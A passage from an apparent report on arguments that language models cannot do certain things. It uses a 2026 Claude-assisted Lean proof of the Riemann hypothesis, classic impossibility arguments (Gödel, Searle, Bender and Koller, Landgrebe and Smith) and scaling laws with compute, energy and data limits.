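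*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of the work, which divides the credit between him and Claude. Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he steered the search toward the right version of the full problem. An existing proof of a related statement relies on a quantity called multiplicity, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute by applying a construction called a theta lift many times in a row. Claude suggested how many times to apply it, and Alpöge expected this step to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Near the end, Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me".

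Some people would give Claude no credit. In July 2026, after Alpöge had used Claude to find a counterexample to another famous conjecture, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) called Claude an inanimate tool in the mathematician's hand, "just like a piece of chalk". Unlike chalk, though, Claude can suggest the next step. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Alpöge admitted that he presented the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it, so he can't have dictated the parts he hadn't mastered.

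Lean checked the proof, and Mathlib supplied the definitions and basic theorems. Alpöge and Claude had to write everything else, about eight times as many lines as Mathlib contains. How much Lean helped them find the proof is less clear. Alpöge says the two "also formalized the arguments", which suggests at least some of the ideas came before the formalization.

An earlier attempt gives a rough idea of what Alpöge contributed. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis when asked, but had found a new result on a related problem, which Alpöge and a colleague then examined. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* identified the system as an unreleased research version of Claude. Claude later succeeded when Alpöge guided it throughout instead of examining its work afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because the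 model may have changed in between, and because OpenAI had published an argument on 6 October that became the starting point of Alpöge's timeline. A number theorist who blogs as Persiflage credits Alpöge with unusual skill at this kind of work, but can't tell how much of the success is due to that skill rather than to better models and more computation (*Initial Thoughts on RH*, 2026).

### Marcus's objections

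Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were reading too much into it. He wrote that AI did not prove the hypothesis alone and that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have done so. He is right about the first point. The second is a new impossibility claim. The failed attempt in August is modest evidence for it, but it would be a mistake to extend the claim to all new mathematics. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of guidance and the results OpenAI had released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

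Marcus also wrote that the proof doesn't mean AGI has arrived, since AGI wouldn't have needed a human guide. His conclusion is correct, because a proof in one field can't show a full range of abilities, but his reason is weak. No mathematician had proved the hypothesis without Claude's help either, and that is no evidence that mathematicians lack general intelligence.

His complaint about quality became outdated sooner. He called the result hardly elegant at 250,000 pages, the length of the written version that Alpöge chose not to publish, and said he had heard of no new techniques. Three days later, as Rubinstein records, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, though it still takes some central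 steps from the Lean code without proving them. Alpöge's account does describe new ideas, but Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, judged four days after the release that it was too early to say whether they would help elsewhere. In any case, the proof refutes "no language model will help to prove this" whether or not it is elegant.

The strongest objection is Marcus's point that Lean and Mathlib have no equivalent in medicine, business or robotics, where answers are much harder to verify. A checker lets a system that rarely succeeds try many times and discard its failures. Without one, somebody has to pick out the good answer some other way, and a doctor can't test a hundred proposed treatments on a patient and keep the best.

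Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, draws the boundary in nearly the same place. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test". Unlike Marcus, he thinks this covers a great deal, including improving AI. So they disagree mainly about how many important tasks can be tested easily and reliably.

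Marcus compares the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which he describes as brute force that didn't generalise to much else. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers questions about history. The comparison would hold if the skills behind the proof turned out to be useless outside mathematics and code. Williams takes that possibility seriously, and imagines models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

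Finally, Marcus argued that the stock market had barely reacted, and that AI remains too untrustworthy for many uses and too unprofitable to justify the investment. Share prices are poor evidence of what a model can do, because proving a famous theorem may earn no money. The results of Humanity's First Exam give some support to his separate point about trust.

### Which claims the proof refutes

The proof refutes the claim that no system built around a language model will help to solve a problem that generations of mathematicians could not. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem had already refuted it in September, but the Riemann hypothesis was more famous and people expected it to remain unsolved for longer. According to Mowshowitz, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected a solution around 2035 shortly before the announcement.

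It also refutes the popular idea that language models can only repeat what they have read. The objection that they only recombine it doesn't identify a limit on what they can do, because if a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as mere recombination, so does most of what human mathematicians publish. The proof certainly recombines a great deal, since it draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, according to a remark by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio that Torres cites.

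The proof doesn't refute broader claims about what language models can't do. It doesn't show whether Claude grasps meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, or whether scaling alone leads to human-level intelligence. Cheng can still say that the guarantee of correctness came from Lean. The proof arguably strengthens Marcus's own recommendation to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, since Alpöge did something of the kind. It is also consistent with the claim that language models will never do mathematics reliably without a checker.

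The claim that a model could not have proved the hypothesis without an expert is now hard to test on the hypothesis itself, because future models will probably have the proof in their training data. Defenders of the claim would need to choose another open problem and say in advance how much human help the model may have.

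## Kinds of limit, and what a claim of each kind must show

"Language models can't do X" might mean that X would cost too much, which someone can support by estimating the cost, or that no computer of any kind could do X, which needs a proof.

Guerzhoy sorts arguments against language models into five types by what they imply about human-level language: that it is uncomputable, computable but intractable, tractable but unlearnable from a feasible amount of data, beyond what the architecture can represent, or not a computational process at all. The table adds two practical limits and orders the claims roughly from weakest to strongest.

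| Limit | Claim | What would support it | What would refute it | Could scaling help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too costly | X is possible but not worth the price | Prices and a forecast | Someone doing X at a profit | Often, if a better model needs fewer attempts |
| Short of resources | The world lacks the chips, energy or data for X | Estimates of need and supply | A larger supply, or a method that needs less | Only until the resource runs out |
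| Unlearnable | No feasible data and training would teach a model X | A proof about the data the model would really get | One trained model that does X | Yes, unless the need for data grows exponentially |
| Intractable | The work for X grows too fast for any computer | A proof that covers the cases that matter | An efficient method for those cases | Very little |
| Not representable | No setting of this network's weights does X | A proof about the architecture | One setting that does X | More data can't; more layers or a chain of thought might |
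| Uncomputable | No program does X, even with unlimited time | A proof about all programs | One program that does X in every case | No |
| Conceptually excluded | Nothing such a system does would count as X | An argument about what X is | A flaw in that argument | No |

The order is rough because the limits differ in scope as well as strength. An architectural limit holds however a model is trained, but developers can escape it by changing the architecture. An intractable problem is hard for every architecture, though often only in its largest or worst cases.

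### What the formal proofs look like

Architectural claims are the easiest to prove, because a network is a mathematical object. A single-layer perceptron, a simple network from the 1950s, takes two inputs x and y, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if ax + by is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. No choice of a, b and t makes it output 1 exactly when the inputs differ. Outputting 0 for (0, 0) requires t to be at least 0. Outputting 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1) requires a and b to both be greater than t. But then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 for (1, 1).

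The proof covers every possible setting of the weights, so more training data would not help, though a second layer would. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made such limits famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Guerzhoy notes that people can also read Minsky and Papert as claiming that networks with several layers could not manage complex functions at any practical size, a much broader claim that does not follow from the proofs about one layer.

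Most simple proofs of this kind don't apply to networks with more layers. Mathematicians showed in 1989 that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy, if it has enough units. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, point out that this shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

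Some tasks, such as encryption, are easy to do but infeasible to learn from examples. A computer with the secret key can encrypt a message quickly, but if the cipher is secure, no feasible number of examples will teach a learner to do the same without the key. Human language is not much like a cipher, so a proof that some data are unlearnable doesn't show that human data are. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Guerzhoy argues that a proof about human-like AI would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and account for the learning method's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some patterns over others. For instance, networks designed for natural images learn to recognise them far more easily than a blind search would.

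Guerzhoy finds that a surprisingly large number of arguments against language models are about learnability, including some that sound stronger. LeCun's argument about world models is one, because a large enough network could represent a world model and the dispute is over whether it can learn one from text. Another is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's argument that the models can't reason about interventions, such as what would happen if a doctor changed a treatment. The finding partly reflects Guerzhoy's default assumption that a network could represent any mechanism critics say the models lack. He reads Marcus's argument about symbolic reasoning, however, as a claim about architecture or intractability. If he is right about the others, a single trained model could refute each of them, and scaling might produce such a model.

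Intractability proofs usually depend on the assumption that P ≠ NP. Roughly, this means that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but that no efficient method can find in every case. Most computer scientists believe the assumption, but Guerzhoy stresses that it is unproven. Even if it is true, efficient methods may still solve typical cases or come close to the best answer. For example, delivery companies plan good routes every day, although finding the shortest route through many cities is intractable in general.

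The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human-level thought requires solving the frame problem, working out what a new event changes and what it leaves unchanged. The general problem is intractable, but nobody has shown that people solve it in general. Guerzhoy therefore classes Fodor's argument as a claim that human-level language *may be* intractable. Such a conjecture needs less support than a definite claim.

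### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument that human thought is uncomputable comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who published it in 1961. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed it in two books. It starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems. For any consistent formal system F that covers simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that in effect states "F does not prove this sentence". A consistent F can't prove G, so G is true. Lucas argued as follows:

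1. A machine that does mathematics is a concrete instance of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, it can't prove its sentence G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. Therefore the mathematician is not that machine, whichever machine it is.

Lucas took step 1 to be true by definition. He wrote that being such an instance is "of the essence of being a machine" (quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, 2025).

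The standard reply to step 3 is that the mathematician knows only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that conditional too. To do better than the machine, the mathematician would have to see that F is consistent, and people are not reliable judges of consistency. The logician Gottlob Frege, for example, wrongly believed that his own system was consistent.

Alan Turing had already answered step 1. He wrote that the argument "rests essentially on the condition that the machine must not make errors", which intelligence doesn't require (quoted in *Beyond Turing Machines*, 2009). Like people, language models make errors, and they also contradict themselves, so Gödel's theorem places no limit on what they can say about G.

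The computer scientist Scott Aaronson adds a third reply in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). A programmer could easily make a computer print "I believe that F is consistent" and defend the belief when questioned. Lucas and Penrose would have to answer that the computer doesn't truly understand what it prints, but then they would be giving up their original claim that people can pass a test that computers must fail.

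### Finite on paper, impossible in practice

Aaronson also gives a general reason to doubt that uncomputability could stop a machine from conversing like a person. People judge whether they are talking to a conscious being after exchanging a finite amount of information, at a generous estimate no more than 10²⁰ bits. In principle, a table could list every possible conversation up to that length and, beside each, what a particular person would say next. A program that looked up its replies in the table would converse exactly as that person does. The table is finite, so the task is computable, even though the table would not fit in the observable universe.

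Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a memorizing machine could keep talking. He assumed that speech carries about 1,000 bits a minute (200 words at five bits each). Each extra bit of speech doubles the number of possible conversations, so a machine that stores N bits can cover only about log₂ N bits of speech. A machine as large as the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (far smaller than any particle), could store about 2⁶¹⁰ bits. It would run out of replies in under 37 seconds, and a universe ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds. Accounting for the time signals need to cross the machine reduces the limit to about 27 seconds.

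A task whose computing needs grow exponentially is therefore a borderline case. Strictly speaking, the machine is only short of resources, but no supply that physics allows would be enough. If each step doubles the computation needed, a thousandfold increase in computing power allows about ten more steps.

Aaronson suggests that Penrose could have made a better argument from this by conjecturing that *every* program able to pass for human needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. That would make the task impossible in practice, but Aaronson knew of no compelling evidence for the conjecture and saw little hope of a proof. Language models now provide some evidence against it. A standard transformer's computation grows roughly with the square of the length of the text, far slower than exponentially, and models can keep up very long conversations. A defender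 of the conjecture would have to argue that a strict enough test would still expose them as machines.

The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson a variant in which an efficient program exists but finding it takes exponential resources. This would be a limit on learnability that scaling could do little to overcome.

### The Chinese room and the octopus

The philosopher John Searle argued that computers can't understand language, even if they could answer perfectly. In his thought experiment, reprinted as *The Chinese Room*, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. The person follows the rules to answer questions in Chinese, and nobody outside can tell the answers from a native speaker's, but the person still doesn't understand a word. A computer running a program also only manipulates symbols by rule, so Searle concludes in *Minds,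 Brains, and Programs* (1980) that "no program by itself is sufficient for thinking". He did think some machines can think, namely brains and anything with the same causal powers.

Many critics reply that the person is only part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could become the whole system by memorising the rule book, and would still understand no Chinese. Other critics, Aaronson reports, say that Searle's description of the program encourages readers to imagine something like the giant lookup table, which could not exist. A program small enough to run would need to represent concepts, learn and reason, and it is much less obvious that such a program understands nothing. Searle could still insist that it only manipulates symbols.

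No answer from a language model could refute Searle's Chinese room argument, because the argument already assumes that the answers are perfect. For the same reason, it gives no grounds for predicting that a model will fail at anything. To get a prediction, a critic has to add a premise that links understanding to behaviour, such as "only a system that understands Chinese can answer new questions in it". Searle's own story contradicts that premise, so a critic can't rely on both.

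Bender and Koller do add a premise of this kind in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent it can convey, and understanding as recovering i from e. They argue that a system trained on text alone has nothing to learn these pairs from, because text contains only the expressions.

They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It manages small talk, since that needs little more than coherence. When A describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only offer something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Then a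 bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world.

Julian Michael's 2020 essay *To Dissect an Octopus* distinguishes a conceptual reading of this story from a behavioural one. On the conceptual reading, it is a category error to say that a system trained only on form has learned meaning. On the behavioural reading, some test will eventually expose the octopus. Michael points out that the behavioural claim is weak because Bender and Koller don't say which test will expose it, so if the octopus passes one test, they can always propose another.

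They expect it to fail because people constantly say new things, so a system that hasn't learned meaning would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. This assumes that memorising is the only alternative to learning meaning in their sense. A system that worked out the regularities behind the messages wouldn't need to store them all. Whether text is enough to learn those regularities is a question about learnability, which experiments can help answer.

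Bender and Koller imagine a model that trains on all the Java programs on GitHub without ever seeing one run, and argue that it could not learn what the programs do. They concede that GitHub also contains unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a certain input, and that a learner built to interpret these tests could conceivably learn what Java means. They count the tests as partial grounding, a connection to something beyond form. But unit tests are also text, and if ordinary text can supply grounding, their principle about pure form could be true and still not apply to models that train on real text.

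### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith claim that human-level machine intelligence is mathematically impossible. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* first appeared in 2022. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out its argument in steps, which are roughly these:

1. The human brain is a complex system, whose behaviour depends on its context and history and never settles into a fixed pattern.
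2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. No such model of a complex system is possible.
4. Therefore human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith base step 3 on the idea that complex systems are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps going typically loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are also non-ergodic, so the situations in which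 a model is used will always differ from its training data, and good results in training don't guarantee good results in use.

They are right that there is no guarantee, but a system can do well without one. The gamble also counts against their argument, because it is non-ergodic yet two lines of arithmetic describe it exactly. They say this simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. If so, something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model.

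Rapaport objects that the book supports only the claim that no *known* mathematics can model complex systems, while its conclusion requires that no mathematics ever could. Turing's proof about the halting problem, by contrast, shows that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and this includes programs that nobody has written yet. Rapaport also rejects step 2, since a machine could be as intelligent as people without copying anyone's brain. Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say in *Why machines do not understand* that machines can at best emulate the mind partially, as a forecast emulates the weather. But partial forecasts are useful, and Rapaport notes that people also get by with incomplete models of the world.

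Without step 2, the argument is mostly a claim about learnability, that no sample of human behaviour can prepare a machine for new situations. Unlike Searle, Landgrebe and Smith predict failures. They expect machines to fail on any sequence of tokens absent from the training data. Taken literally, this is false, because most long sentences are new and language models answer them all the time. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude released six weeks later was not in any training data either. Landgrebe and Smith would have to say what kind of novelty they mean.

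### A checklist for impossibility claims

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed dozens of impossibility results and found that some were too specific to be widely useful or depended on unstated assumptions. An argument that language models can't do something should meet five conditions:

1. It defines the system, including whether the model may use a chain of thought, tools or other models.
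2. It defines the task and how reliably a system must do it. "Human-like" is too vague for a proof.
3. It covers the data and learning method that developers would actually use. Guerzhoy faults van Rooij and colleagues' claimed proof on this point.
4. It covers approximate solutions and likely extensions of the system. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security, but a system without a guarantee may still be secure nearly all the time.
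5. It doesn't apply with equal force to human brains, which do the things in question.

Guerzhoy uses the last condition to argue against claims of intractability. Suppose that physical processes produced human beings, and that producing anything capable of human-level language is intractable if P ≠ NP. Then either P = NP, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy thinks it more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP, as a minority of computer scientists do, than to believe that such an unlikely event happened.

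The unlikely event is easier to accept than he suggests because, as he says himself, only a planet where it happened has anyone on it to ask the question. In a large enough universe, it could be extremely rare and still happen somewhere.

His two options also leave out a third, that evolution may have had enough time and organisms to solve the problem on Earth even if P ≠ NP. Intractability is about how the work grows as a problem gets larger, and the Earth is a single case of a single size. Gödel, however, wrote in a 1972 letter that the laws of physics were very unlikely to form a human body within geological time. Aaronson sides with the biologists, but says that nobody is close to being able to use complexity theory to calculate whether four billion years was a reasonable time.

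Landgrebe and Smith also attack the related argument that a computer could in principle simulate a brain because brains are physical. They say it rests on a conjecture about physics, and that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. Their objection is strong against copying a brain particle by particle but weak against building intelligence in some other way, since evolution produced brains without any such measurement.

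Even if Guerzhoy's argument succeeds, it shows only that some physical process can feasibly produce human-level language, not that a language model can. Evolution and a childhood among objects and other people shape the brain, and a transformer might be unable to learn the same things from text. A critic who claims only this can meet the fifth condition, but has to show which part of that history is necessary and why the model's training can't replace it.

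## Limits of compute, energy and data

Some people who say that language models will never reach human-level intelligence mean that the world will run out of chips, electricity, text or money first. Such a claim depends on how much of each resource an improvement requires and how much of it exists. Scaling laws describe how much is required, at least for improvements in prediction error.

### The scaling law

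Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the standard measure of prediction error. To calculate it, a tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

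N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from finite data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with infinitely many parameters and tokens, which researchers call the irreducible loss. They call the rest the reducible loss.

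Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to more than 400 models and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the data, using about the same amount of computation. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94, and it did beat Gopher on most benchmarks. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

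The fitted values were somewhat wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. They also found the original margins of error far too narrow for the number of models involved.

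### What it costs to halve the loss

Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade parameters against data. With the best balance, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b), which is about −0.15 with the original values and −0.18 with the corrected ones.

An older and more pessimistic figure comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan, a physicist then working with OpenAI, and colleagues. They found that loss fell in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.05. At that rate, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation.

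With an exponent of −0.15, halving the reducible loss takes only about 90 times the computation, and with −0.18 about 50 times. Much of the difference comes from the floor, E. Kaplan's formula had no E, so it treated all of the loss as reducible, and a curve that is flattening towards a floor looks like one with a very small exponent. Giving "a million times" as the computation needed for progress is therefore ambiguous without specifying which loss is to be halved.

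### Why the floor is not a ceiling on ability

Some text is impossible to predict. No predictor can expect a loss below 0.69 per flip on a record of fair coin flips. Ordinary text also contains many unpredictable choices, such as the name a novelist gives a minor character. E is an estimate of this unpredictability, so it depends on the text and on how software divides it into tokens.

A model that reached the floor, E, would be extremely capable. To predict the words after "The murderer was" in a detective novel as well as possible, it would have to solve the case, if the clues allow it. The formula therefore doesn't set a level of ability at which improvement must stop. However, E is extrapolated from the results of one family of models. If those models could never learn some pattern, E would include their failure to predict it, along with whatever is truly unpredictable.

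People's abilities don't come from predicting text well either. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at this than even a small version of GPT-3, although the people were far more capable in most other ways.

### Text

Under the scaling law, a developer who keeps adding parameters but runs out of text will soon gain very little. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the trends of the time continued, developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. The estimate is about ten times the text in LeCun's comparison with vision, partly because it counts several passes over the same good text.

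As of the end of 2026, the leading American companies don't say how much text they use. Alibaba says it trained its Qwen3 models in 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of the estimated stock. If text is running short, that has not yet stopped pretraining from improving. The charts in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, show the loss still falling at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

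Developers can also reuse the text they have. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as having new text, though further repetition soon adds little. Another option is synthetic data, which is text that models write. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write some of Qwen3's training text. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that a series of models degrades if each one trains only on the output of the one before, because rare patterns disappear. Other researchers found that keeping the original human text in the training data prevents this.

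Synthetic text is most useful when something outside the model adds information. If a model writes a thousand attempted proofs and the proof checker Lean accepts ten, those ten are new, correct examples. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of feedback, so it needs tasks and graders more than it needs human text. But good tasks are also scarce. Anthropic has several thousand environments for reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes a 'speed limit' for AI, Anthropic responds") reports evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

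### Computation and money

In 2024 Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost was growing 2.4-fold a year, and that a single run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 at that rate. After another ten years of such growth, a run would cost more than $6 trillion, about a fifth of the annual output of the United States. The growth will have to slow at some point, perhaps soon.

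If growth in computation slows, progress need not slow by as much, because developers also learn to do more with the same computation. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Growth of four to five times a year since then would put training runs at about 5 × 10²⁷ by now. But on 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released this year took less than 10²⁶, including some that advanced the frontier. He credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most Claude models this year took under 10²⁶ FLOPs to train").

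A post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A reply points out that the word "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models used more. Kaplan still thinks that computation may be the most important resource in AI research, 凤凰网科技 reports.

Running a trained model is also getting cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. A task that costs too much this year may therefore be affordable next year,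 even if no one builds a larger model.

### Energy

A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at typical efficiency. Including cooling and other equipment, the run uses around 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity, about as much as 10,000 American homes use in a year. The electricity costs $8 million at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, while renting the chips costs $140 million at $2 an hour, so the electricity bill doesn't limit a run of this size.

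The largest training runs are difficult to supply with enough power in one place at one time. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected in August 2025 that the largest run of 2030 would draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts. The largest runs at the time of the projection drew 100 to 150 megawatts. The top of the projected range is about 3% of the average electricity consumption of the United States. A country could supply that much, but power stations and transmission lines take years to build. Developers can partly avoid this problem by splitting a run between several sites.

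More efficient chips would help too. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each operation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that today's kind of chip could become about 200 times as efficient as the best of that year. The limit set by physics is much further away. Rolf Landauer's 1961 principle implies that erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Even if each operation has to erase a thousand bits, the H100 uses over 200,000 times the minimum.

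### Coveney and Succi's wall

The computational scientists Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi turned the small exponents into an argument against language models in *The Wall Confronting Large Language Models* (2025). In outline:

1. A language model's error falls as a very small power of the resources that go into it.
2. Scientific work requires errors far smaller than today's.
3. Therefore the resources needed to make language models reliable enough for science are out of reach.

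With an exponent of 0.05, reducing error tenfold takes 10²⁰ times the computation. An increase of that size over GPT-4, run on H100 chips, would use the Sun's entire energy output for about six weeks. Random sampling, which physicists regard as slow, has an exponent of 0.5 and needs only a hundredfold increase for the same reduction.

Coveney and Succi also suggest that the exponents are so small because a network learns complicated patterns by turning bell-shaped distributions of numbers into irregular ones, in which extreme values, including large errors, are more common. They add that the number of meaningless correlations in a dataset grows quickly with its size. This second point is weaker than it seems, because researchers measure loss on text the model has not seen, where a meaningless correlation would make predictions worse.

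The argument's weak step is inferring reliability from loss. The first premise is well supported if "error" means loss, but the second uses "error" to mean wrong answers. A model can get far more answers right while its loss, an average over all tokens, barely changes.

Developers can also reduce wrong answers with less computation than it takes to lower the loss. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent. The majority of eleven answers will be right almost 99% of the time, so eleven times the computation cuts the error rate about seventeenfold. In practice voting helps less, because the errors aren't independent, as the repeated mistakes in Humanity's First Exam showed. Coveney and Succi are right that pretraining on ever more text would be a hopeless way to reach scientific reliability, but few developers now rely on pretraining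 alone.

### The loss figures of 2026

Until recently, outsiders could only guess how the loss of the leading models was changing. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures going back to GPT-3.5 (2022). OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not trained on. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that loss is the measure to watch, because most other AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a lot of data.

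According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is about a sixth, and by Kaplan's 2020 exponent it takes only about 37 times the computation.

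The loss also began to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR proposes an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures") reports that METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. If developers had only multiplied their computation by the same factor each year, a scaling law would have predicted smaller falls over time, as the loss approached its floor.

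OpenAI plotted loss against time, not computation, so the steep fall doesn't show that the scaling law has broken. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against computation, and without that chart no one can tell how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods. A post in *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used the computing capacity that had built up. If so, the steep fall reflects OpenAI catching up and may not last.

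Part of the pattern could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the code sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for that. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less dramatically, which is some evidence that the acceleration is real.

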